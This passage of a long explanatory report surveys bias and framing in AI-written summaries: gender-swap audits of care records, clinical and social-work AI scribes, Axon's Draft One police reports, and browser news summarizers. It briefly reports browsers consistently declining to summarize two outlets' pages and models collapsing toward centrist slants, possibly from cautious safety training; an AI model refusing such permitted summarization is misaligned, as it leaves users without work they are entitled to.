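Some indirect evidence suggests that wording affects decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which models recommended less aggressive treatment as stigmatizing language increased. The audit tested how models respond to openly stigmatizing words, so the result may not hold for milder words or for human managers. It would still matter if a council used one LLM to summarize records and another to prioritize them.

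### Tests of newer models

The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 that Rickman tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and newer models have since replaced them. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* points out that it is unclear which models councils use. The results therefore don't show that any particular product is biased. They also don't show that Llama 3 is unbiased in other tasks, and Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

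Most of the newer swap tests in medicine measure decisions instead of summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes the gender and first name of emergency patients while keeping their symptoms, vital signs and history the same. It also changes each separately to find out which has an effect. In other triage audits cited by *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, swapping gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions across five commercial models. Some of those changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

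The effects were much smaller in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which used 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. For the same X-ray, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook about 0.04 points better than men's on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated women's outlook slightly worse than men's, and GPT-5.4 showed no sex effects.

These results support Rickman's finding that models differ, so a buyer has to test the particular model in the product. They are only weak evidence of how current models word a care record. Rickman's portraits had at most 500 words, whereas a real care record can cover decades. Better test material is becoming available. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes 70 invented hospital patients with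 20 to 50 notes each.

### What a swap test misses

While building their invented records, Poulett and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o gave nearly every patient a penicillin allergy. They recognized the error because they knew roughly how common the allergy is. A gender swap would not have revealed it, because both the men and the women would have had the allergy.

A summarizer can have a similar default about what to emphasize. Suppose a portrait lists five things a woman finds difficult and five she does well, and the model keeps four difficulties and no abilities. If it does the same for a man, the two summaries don't differ and the model passes, but both people appear more helpless than their social worker described them. A model that kept only the abilities would also pass, and both people might get too little care. Llama 3's good result is compatible with either default.

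Swap tests also have to exclude some of the cases where gender matters most. Rickman removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would not produce a comparable situation. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out 22 cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian and prostate complaints. The tests therefore don't measure any bias in how a model summarizes these cases.

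Swapping gender terms also takes the original note as given. If a social worker wrote less about a woman's pain than she would have written about a man's, both versions will have the same gap. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" doesn't change how someone talks, so the method is of little use for testing how a scribe that works from recorded speech handles dialect or hesitation.

Comparing summaries with their source can reveal a default that affects everyone. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, did this with 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One of their measures scores how far a model shifts the emotional content:

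shift = 2(m − d) / (|m| + |d|)

Here d is the score of the interview and m is the average score of the model's summaries of it. If words about sadness make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the shift is 2(3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. A model with a shift of 0.4 for every speaker makes everybody sound sadder, which a swap test would miss. Some shift is expected, though, because summaries drop small talk, so emotional words make up a larger share of the text that remains.

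Subbiah and colleagues found both racial and gender bias, including stereotypes against men expressing emotion. One man had described doing well at school before family troubles and addiction. The summary left out his early success and presented addiction as the story of his whole life. Because the men and women in the study told different stories, a gap between groups may partly reflect what they said. An audit therefore needs both a swap, which holds the story constant, and a comparison with the source, which can reveal a default that affects both groups.

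### Social workers' experience of AI scribes

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a study of AI transcription in social work across 17 local authorities. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes the participants as 39 social workers, including senior staff. But Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers and also included managers and outside experts.

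Most participants liked the tools. Some spent half as much time on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they weren't typing, and one used the time she saved to ask children about their day at school.

The drafts also contained serious errors. One indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. The social worker caught the error before it reached the file. Other drafts contained the wrong names. A speech recognizer can insert made-up text during a pause, as Whisper did, and an LLM can add more when it writes the note, so it is hard to tell from the draft which system introduced an error.

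Other complaints concerned emphasis and tone. A draft might focus on the weather or someone's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. Some social workers found the drafts "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred" as they wanted, meaning that they described a case more than a person. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting that language.

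The social worker also makes choices when she rewrites the text. A formal tone may suit a court report, while a warmer one may suit a file that the child will ask to read as an adult. She at least knows the child and can explain her wording. A tool that uses the same tone for everyone would pass a swap test even if the tone was unsuitable.

Social workers varied widely in how they checked AI drafts. Some compared drafts line by line with their memory of the conversation, and a few spent so long on it that they saved no time. Others read a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the file. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several had seen likely AI errors in their colleagues' records. Councils' evaluations tended to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records.

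At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, called his council's tool "a Dictaphone and a typist". He reported that it saved up to nine hours a week in a pilot and made records more detailed. His staff must edit every note. But the tool does more than record and type. It also lists the actions agreed in a supervision meeting, which requires judging what was agreed.

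### What clinical scribes leave out

AI scribes for doctors have been tested more, and omissions are their most common fault. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* compared five products on simulated appointments. The rate of omission errors ranged from 13.3% to 34.1%, while the rate of errors that added something false or unsupported ranged from 0.9% to 6.9%. The product that omitted the most also wrote the shortest notes, averaging 271 words, while the others averaged 446 to 516.

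To count omissions, someone must decide what the note should have contained, and professions disagree about that. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated the succinctness of AI notes lower than physicians did. The paper suggests that psychologists may miss the personal and social context that concise notes leave out, although the groups were small. Some omissions are less debatable. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, family doctors adjusted nearly every summary, and several reported that risk factors were sometimes missing.

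Clinicians also leave things out, so it is fairest to compare AI notes with the notes clinicians would otherwise have written. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance.

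When a patient needs an interpreter, an AI scribe's note also depends on the interpreter's choices. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated appointments containing 20 interpreter errors, 10 in interpreting the patient and 10 in interpreting the clinician. The scribes carried 8 and 10 of the patient errors into the note, but only 3 and 2 of the clinician errors, probably because notes mostly record what patients report. Patients who need an interpreter therefore have more to lose from a mistake than the clinician does.

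### False statements and choices of emphasis

Some statements in AI-drafted clinical notes are false under any documentation convention. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that an AI scribe can also turn a doctor's question into a patient's statement if it assigns the words to the wrong speaker.

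Rewording is harder to judge. A psychiatrist quoted in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had asked a patient, "could you hear any voices". The AI scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", which the psychiatrist thought was a very good rendering. Colleagues will understand the phrase at once, but the paper warns that it may imply a more specific assessment than took place. A patient reading her own file might also take "denied" to mean that the doctor doubted her.

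*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes an invented example that shows how much rewording can count as accurate. The doctor says the patient's heart sounds are clear, and the note reads "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs", naming three specific abnormal sounds. The patient says his blood pressure is around 130 over 80 "most days", and the note gives that figure as his average. In the example, the note is considered free of errors because every claim has some basis in the transcript. Most doctors would probably agree, though "most days" allows for some days with worse readings.

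The paper's title states a related problem with using LLMs to check notes. A checker can search the transcript for support for each sentence in a note, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the transcript and determine what should have been in the note, which again requires a standard of importance.

Human checkers also have difficulty detecting bias like Gemma's. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. The social worker sees only one summary of one woman. If it says that she manages well despite her limitations, the social worker can't tell that the same notes about a man would have produced a summary calling him unable to cope.

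### What carers think of AI note-taking

In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues asked carers in England how fair they found an assessment of a fictional person named Alex. They recruited 1,127 carers, many of whom looked after someone who had been through a real assessment, and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read one of three versions. In the first, the social worker typed notes. In the second, AI wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it.

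The table gives net agreement with four of the nine statements, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Saw Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
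| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

The carers rated checked summaries about as highly as typed notes for information and transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating Alex as a person. They rated unchecked summaries much lower on nearly everything. The sample did not represent the whole public, and the unchecked version described a social worker being careless, which may have lowered its ratings by itself.

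The experiment's checks were for accuracy, so the results don't show how carers would feel about an accurate summary that played down Alex's needs. Their written comments, which come closer to that question, were sorted by Meers and colleagues into four attitudes. Enthusiasts welcomed the tools, pragmatists thought them inevitable, cautious adopters accepted them on conditions, and a fourth group resisted any AI in social care. Many cautious adopters wanted the person assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. That could help with emphasis as well as errors, because people know what a summary of their own life has left out. But some of the people in Rickman's records had dementia and would need someone to go through the summary with them.

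## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report usually reaches a supervisor and a prosecutor before the person it describes reads it, and it is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports influence decisions about whether police had legal grounds to act, whether a suspect stays in jail before trial, and what plea bargain follows. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports for the details.

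In 2024 Axon, which makes the Taser and is the leading maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One, which writes the first version of a police report. Murphy and O'Brien reported in *Cops are using AI to write reports* (2024) that officers in Oklahoma City were using it by that August. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper mostly by Axon staff, reports that 326 agencies were piloting the system.

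### From the recording to the draft

The March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, where a speech recognizer transcribes it.
2. Five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One, select one or more recordings, and enter the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
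3. The officer chooses a length and can add details by speaking or typing.
4. An LLM receives the transcript, the added details and Axon's instructions, and writes a narrative.
5. The officer fills in blanks, edits the text, and types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection.

The transcript may already contain the errors that speech recognizers make with dialect. It also captures only sound. Report-writing software can analyse images too, as the data scientist Anthony Berghammer explains in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), so leaving them out is a choice. There is a good reason for it, since a model that described the video would have to judge whether a hand moving towards a pocket looked like a threat. But without the images, a nod, a shrug or a frightened face goes unrecorded unless somebody mentions it. A deputy police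 chief in Anchorage, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the same point about things his officers saw but didn't say.

Axon advises officers to describe their observations and decisions aloud during a call, and to repeat back what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This is sensible on a noisy street, but the transcript may then capture the officer's paraphrase more clearly than the speaker's own words. Draft One supports only English, so Axon suggests that officers who can translate other languages do so aloud. The draft then uses that translation, which may be its only version of what the person said. The officer translating may also be investigating that person.

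Microphones also pick up irrelevant speech. In Heber City, Utah, a police report drafted by AI described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Any officer would catch that error, but might miss a line from a crime drama that fit the report.

Draft One now uses more than audio, but it still doesn't use the images. Axon (2026) announced in April that the software would analyse the transcript and generate questions for the officer, such as what actions they took and why. According to the May edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), drafts made in Axon's own records system also include whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere on the report form.

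That last change could weaken an earlier safeguard. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the incident type and charge level entered in step 2 aren't used in the draft, to avoid premature conclusions about the suspect. If the officer has already named an offence on the form, the same conclusion could now reach the LLM anyway.

By default, the software writes the draft in the first person, as the officer, though departments can switch to the third person. Officers conventionally write "I" and can easily adopt a first-person draft as their own, but readers can't tell which observations the officer remembered and which the software took from the recording. Axon also lets agencies combine several officers' videos into one draft, so an officer's first-person report may describe a conversation that only a colleague heard.

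### Relevance, wording and length

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample draft about a man stopped for speeding in a school zone. One sentence reads, "The driver acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit."

The sample doesn't include the driver's own words. Suppose he said, "Oh, sorry, I didn't know it was 25 here." One police officer might reasonably summarize that as acknowledging the infraction. Another might write that the driver apologized and said he hadn't known the limit, which is less of an admission, since people apologize to police officers for many reasons. A prosecutor who reads "acknowledged the infraction" can't tell whether the driver admitted speeding or was being polite, and nothing in that phrase shows that the wording was a choice.

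EFF raises a similar worry about "yeah". People say it to show they are listening, and a draft could record it as agreement or even a confession. EFF poses this as a question and gives no figures on how often it happens.

The sample also reflects a judgment about which details matter. It has bracketed blanks for details missing from the audio, including how the officer measured the speed, anything odd about the licence, and why he gave a warning instead of a ticket. A supervisor would want to know these things. There is no blank for whether a speed limit sign was visible, which the driver might want on record.

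Axon's instructions to the LLM set much of this standard. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024), Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes an Axon executive who called these instructions a "law enforcement layer". They cover what a good report looks like, what to include and leave out, and when to ask the officer for more. Axon does not share the wording. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that police also can't inspect how such software selects people, actions and context. On the RTI International podcast, the criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, said an AI-drafted report combines the officer's material, the vendor's instructions and the model. Agencies can examine only the officer's material.

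Police departments may soon supply some of the conventions themselves. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred terms, formatting and structure by comparing past drafts with the reports officers submitted. It would keep only rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs of drafts and final reports. This should save officers some editing, but it could also make a questionable habit harder to notice. If most officers in a department changed "said" to "admitted", the software might begin writing "admitted" in everyone's drafts without any officer having to make the change.

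Length affects content too. Officers can choose a report of about 200 words, 300 to 500 words, or 600 to 800 words. The options came from police feedback, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A tester named Younger wanted short reports for some incidents and much longer ones for others. Matching length to the incident makes sense, but the LLM then selects which details to omit. A shorter version of the speeding report could keep the driver's acknowledgement and omit his statement that he hadn't known the limit.

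### What turning off creativity does

The same Axon executive told prosecutors, in a webinar quoted by Stanley, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts". He was probably referring to a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks each next word. The model gives every possible word a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

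P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that only two words can follow "The driver", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "acknowledged" a 60% chance and "said" a 40% chance. About two in five drafts would use "said". At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of "acknowledged" rises to 98%. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly every draft uses "acknowledged".

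Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model produce its most probable wording more consistently. A wording that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives then appears in nearly every draft, and the training data and Axon's instructions still determine which wording that is. A low temperature also doesn't guarantee that the draft is true, because the most probable words can be wrong, as with Whisper's "thanks for watching".

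The setting still has advantages. Two drivers who say the same thing are more likely to get the same wording, and an auditor who repeats a test should get similar results. Axon also says it calibrated Draft One to avoid speculation and embellishment, which could reduce invented details, though the software can still write "acknowledged" instead of "said" without inventing anything.

### Two blind evaluations

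Axon has tested the quality of reports that officers wrote with Draft One and then edited. It recruited 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion to rate 118 reports, half of which officers had written without AI. The experts did not know which reports involved AI. Two experts rated each report from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

| Average rating | Officer alone | Officer with Draft One |
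|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology (p = .033) and coherence (p = .019) were statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues say the same ratings came from 113 pairs of reports, but Axon elsewhere gives 59 reports in each group.

Axon defined neutrality as the absence of bias or a prejudicial tone, and objectivity as the absence of opinions without supporting justification. The sentence "The driver acknowledged the infraction" would probably score well on both. Completeness meant including everything necessary to understand the incident, but by Axon's account, the experts received only the reports. Without the recording, they could notice an obvious gap but could not tell whether a report had left out something the driver said.

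The reports came from agencies that share data with Axon. Axon matched the two groups by incident type and length but did not randomly assign officers to use Draft One, so those who used it may already have been better writers.

Axon also counted strong action words about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk". Draft One reports had fewer of them, with an average score of 0.76 compared with 1.9 for the other reports. Axon suggests that milder wording may better protect the presumption of innocence, but the software also has fewer occasions to write "ran" because it can't see a suspect run. The study didn't count words about the officers' own actions, so it can't show whether Draft One also makes police use of force sound milder.

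A later, independent study reached a less favourable result. According to the ACLU, 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, reviewed 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of these with Draft One, and the reviewers did no better than chance at identifying them. They then rated the reports on clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility.

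Adams, who co-wrote the study, says the AI-assisted reports showed no reliable improvement in overall quality and scored significantly lower on accuracy (p = .038). The estimated effect would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read, although Axon took its own finding on terminology as a sign that Draft One's language is more accessible to all readers.

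The statistical results of both studies warrant caution. When researchers test five qualities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the tests are independent. A strict correction would require a p-value below .01 for each test, and none of the three significant results would meet that threshold. The low accuracy ratings are still the more important finding, because an inaccurate report does more harm than a badly written one.

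But Adams specifically calls this *perceived* accuracy. Experienced supervisors can spot a report that is vague or contradicts itself, but they would have more difficulty spotting a plausible mistake, like the Philadelphia court reporter's "Ben". Neither study, as described, compared the reports with the recordings, which is the only way to tell whether a report changed what people said.

Neither study consulted the people police had stopped, either. The driver in Axon's sample may be the only witness besides the officer, and he knows whether he was admitting anything. Researchers could give the officer and the driver the same report and recording, and ask each to mark what is missing or badly worded. Passages that only the driver objected to would be a good place to look for hidden value choices. It would also help to test whether differently worded reports of the same incident change prosecutors'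 charging decisions, which neither study did.

Axon (2024) says its own studies found no statistically significant difference by race in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. Such a comparison would miss a default that made every driver sound guiltier, just as swapping the gender in care records would miss a default that affected men and women equally.

### Civil-liberties objections and officer review

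Stanley thinks police shouldn't use these tools at all. One of his main objections is that starting from an AI summary of the recording can change what an officer remembers. The officer's memory is separate evidence from the recording, and may include a smell, or that someone seemed frightened. If the summary changes that memory, the court may end up with two pieces of evidence that both come from the recording.

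He also draws on Ferguson's argument that writing reports disciplines the police, because officers who must write down why they stopped or searched someone have to think about the legal limits of their power. Axon (2025) says its newer questions ask for the reasons for a stop, which partly addresses this concern. But police need a lawful reason at the time they act, and a prompt afterwards might help an officer think of a better one. Stanley has a similar worry that the microphone will pick up background speech the officer never heard, and that this speech will end up in the report as a justification for the search.

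Axon answers most concerns about errors by saying that a human reviews every draft. The company tells officers not to assume that a draft is complete or accurate, and the software won't accept a report until they have dealt with every blank. By default, the software is unavailable for felonies and arrests. Agencies can relax that restriction, and Axon executives said in 2024 that most agencies then using the product had enabled it for all incidents.

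Two further safeguards are optional. Agencies can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must find and delete. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies didn't want this feature. Agencies can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but Axon counts moving words as a change, so an officer could meet the target without reconsidering any of them. By default, people with new types of user account can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play the recording, so they can't check a doubtful passage against the audio until an administrator changes the setting.

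Agencies buy Draft One largely to save time, but reviewing its drafts also takes time. A randomized trial by Adams in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no time savings, although about half the officers believed they had saved some. Kulkarni and colleagues report that users claimed to save about 22 minutes per report. The trial is better evidence about time savings, and it gives a reason to be wary of officers' impressions of the tool.

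Stanley accepts a more limited use of AI, in which officers record their own spoken account of an incident, software transcribes it and lightly tidies the text, and the audio is kept with the report. Adams similarly suggests that officers begin with their own notes and edit every sentence at the end. Draft One accepts a spoken account but doesn't store the recording or its text, so others can't check the report against what the officer said.

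Some prosecutors have refused the reports altogether. EFF quotes a memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The office hoped AI-assisted reports would become reliable soon but would not accept them for now.

### Why an unsaved draft matters

At first, Draft One didn't save its original draft. An officer edited the text and pasted it into the department's records, and the original disappeared when they closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager, quoted by EFF in its 2025 investigation, said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

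Without the software's draft, nobody can tell its choices from the officer's. Suppose the final report says that a man "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the LLM may have inferred it from a raised voice and the officer left it in. The final text is the same in both cases. The officer might remember which it was, but an officer accused of lying would have a reason to blame the software.

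Running Draft One again wouldn't show whether the original draft included the gesture. Axon may have changed the model or its instructions since then, and any details the officer added before generating the draft are gone.

Another Axon executive defended the practice by saying that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report begins with text from a company's software. The reply is persuasive, especially since the company's instructions are secret. A defendant may also have a legal interest in the original draft. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that suggests a defendant is not guilty, and Stanley asks whether that duty covers an AI draft that differed from the final report.

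Since then, Axon has added an option to keep the original draft, in response to new legislation. It has also added agency-wide lists of who has used Draft One. The option to keep drafts is available only to American agencies and is off by default. With it on, a defence lawyer who obtained both versions could see which words the officer changed. But if "threatening gesture" was already in the draft, the lawyer still couldn't tell whether the LLM inferred it or the officer supplied it while adding details, because Axon doesn't save what the officer said or typed at that stage.

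## News summaries and the political centre

Summarizing the news involves some of the same decisions as writing a police report, such as whose actions to mention and which verbs to use. Researchers call it framing when the selection and wording of details shape how readers understand an event. Web browsers now summarize news articles for millions of people, and their summaries are often less partisan than the articles. People disagree about whether that makes the summaries neutral.

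### One event, three accurate summaries

Suppose a local newspaper reports the following invented event. On Tuesday, police ordered homeless people to leave a camp of 60 tents outside city hall, under a camping ban that the council passed in March. Police arrested 12 people who refused, and one officer cut his hand. The city had 40 free shelter beds that night. Residents had complained for months about blocked pavements, and by evening the square was open again. Here are three summaries:

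- Police arrested 12 homeless people on Tuesday as they cleared a camp of 60 tents. The city had 40 free shelter beds.
- Twelve campers defied a police order to leave the square outside city hall on Tuesday, and an officer suffered a cut hand.
- The square outside city hall is open again after the city enforced its new camping ban.

The first makes the police the actors and puts the number of tents next to the number of beds, so readers will probably conclude that some people had nowhere to go. The second makes the campers the actors and leaves out the beds. The third mentions neither the campers nor the arrests.

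All three would pass a check for factual accuracy. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to split a summary into sentences and label each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify. The article supports every sentence above, and "defied" is a fair word for refusing a police order. This kind of check also misses omissions, as it does in medical notes.

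In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) tested whether LLMs can remove framing of this kind. A separate LLM turned 60 news articles into 540 versions that kept the facts but changed the evaluative words, the prominence of the people involved or the order of information. Three models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi then had to identify the framing in each version and rewrite the text without it. Their rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving facts for every kind of framing, but reversed only 4% to 7% of the changes. Even when the models correctly identified the framing's type and direction, they reversed only 75 of 1,052 changes.

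The test was hard in one respect, because the models never saw the original articles and could not know the original order of the facts. But they also reversed only 4% to 8% of the changes in evaluative wording, even though a model can remove a loaded word without seeing the original.

### Counting framed summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often summaries contain framing. They gathered 15,499 summaries that 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3, had written of BBC articles. One article concerned a study that had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported this finding. One system described "a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals", which adds a judgment and loses the point of the story.

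Three OpenAI models each labelled every summary as framed or not framed, and the majority label was final. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. Agreement between the models' majority labels and the experts' labels was 0.616, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The jury made mistakes in both directions. The experts confirmed 77.8% of its "framed" labels, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries it had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the totals:

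framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of summaries the jury labelled as framed. If it labels 60 of 100 as framed, the corrected rate is about 53%.

This calibration assumes that the jury makes mistakes at the same rate for every system and topic. If the jury tended to mistake fluent writing for framing, the rates for the most fluent writers would be too high, and the formula wouldn't correct them. All 320 of the experts' examples were machine-written, so the correction is less certain for the human-written summaries used for comparison.

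Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often had higher framing rates than the human writers. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53% for political news, and many exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Models with extra training on BBC summaries had lower rates, which suggests that a model can learn a newsroom's habits. Small models often had lower rates than the human writers, partly because they wrote poor summaries.

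These rates measure whether a summary contains framing, not whether the model changed the article's framing. If the South African article itself had called the sales a scandal, a summary that repeated the word would count as framed even though the model had changed nothing. A bland summary of an angrily worded article would count as unframed, although the model had changed the tone a great deal. Detecting such changes requires scoring the article as well as the summary.

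### Comparing summaries with their articles

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) is an early study that scored both sources and their summaries. It covered four models that are now old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over news interviews and Amazon reviews. For the news interviews, depending on the model, 7% to 9% of summaries were negative when the interview was neutral, and 9% to 13% were neutral when the interview was negative.

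Sentiment is a rough measure of framing. A summary about police arresting homeless people and one about campers defying police are both negative, but the blame falls on different people. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) instead examined the political leaning of summaries of 20,344 articles on issues such as abortion and gun control. Summaries by several well-known models of the time leaned towards the Democrats.

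When the summarizers built into browsers in early 2026 changed the slant of a text, they usually moved it towards the centre. Xia and colleagues had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on a scale from very left to very right. Summaries of neutral articles were also neutral in 94.7% of cases. About three in ten summaries of slanted articles were more neutral than the original, though this share varied by browser.

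| Browser | Left-leaning articles given a more neutral summary | Right-leaning articles given a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% |

Some of this shift may come from scoring errors. GPT-5.2's ratings matched human ones 80% of the time, so it probably rated some neutral articles as slanted. An accurate summary of such an article, if rated neutral, would look like a shift toward the centre. Scoring errors can't easily explain the gap between Edge and the other browsers, since all three summarized the same articles.

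All three browsers also toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (in 41.2% of articles, versus 22.6%). For Democrats, the two figures were almost equal. Xia and colleagues suspect the difference reflects how the articles expressed these views. That could happen if, for instance, praise relied on adjectives, which summaries drop, while criticism relied on events, which they keep.

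An AI summary that makes a slanted article more neutral hides that choice from readers unless it mentions the slant. Xia and colleagues point out that readers can learn from emphasis and emotional tone how important or urgent a journalist considers an event, and that some scholars think openly evaluative language makes a journalist's bias easier to see. Readers of the neutral version still get the journalist's selection of facts, but without the wording that might have made them suspicious.

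Xia and colleagues had to leave out two other outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. A user would at least notice these refusals.

### Requests for left, right, centrist and faithful summaries

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine LLMs to summarize 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. The articles had left, centre or right labels from AllSides, which rates the political bias of news sources. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. A faithful summary counted as a success if its label matched the article's, and each of the others did if its label matched the requested leaning. The table gives the success rates of six of the models.

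| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

When models failed to produce the left or right slant requested, most of the summaries were centrist, and few had the opposite slant. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse. They suggest that safety training may cause it by teaching models to be cautious, and that Grok 4 may be less affected because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid unnecessary refusals. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

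The low scores for faithful summaries, 41% to 44%, may be close to the best possible, so they may not mean that models usually lose an article's politics. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, the agreement between the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and AllSides works out at about 47%, when guessing would give 33%. The judge can't be expected to do much better after reading only a summary.

The AllSides labels may be part of the problem. Park and Kim (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* that these labels apply to outlets, not individual articles. An even-handed report in a right-leaning newspaper is therefore labelled right-leaning, and a faithful summary of it counts as a failure.

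The requests for left and right summaries give better evidence of centre-collapse. Gemini labelled 95% of Grok 4's left summaries as left, so it can recognize an obvious slant, but it found one in only 12% of Qwen's. But few people ask for slanted summaries. The results show that some models resist or fail to follow such a request, which is different from removing the slant from an article that already has one.

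### Several articles and five kinds of fairness

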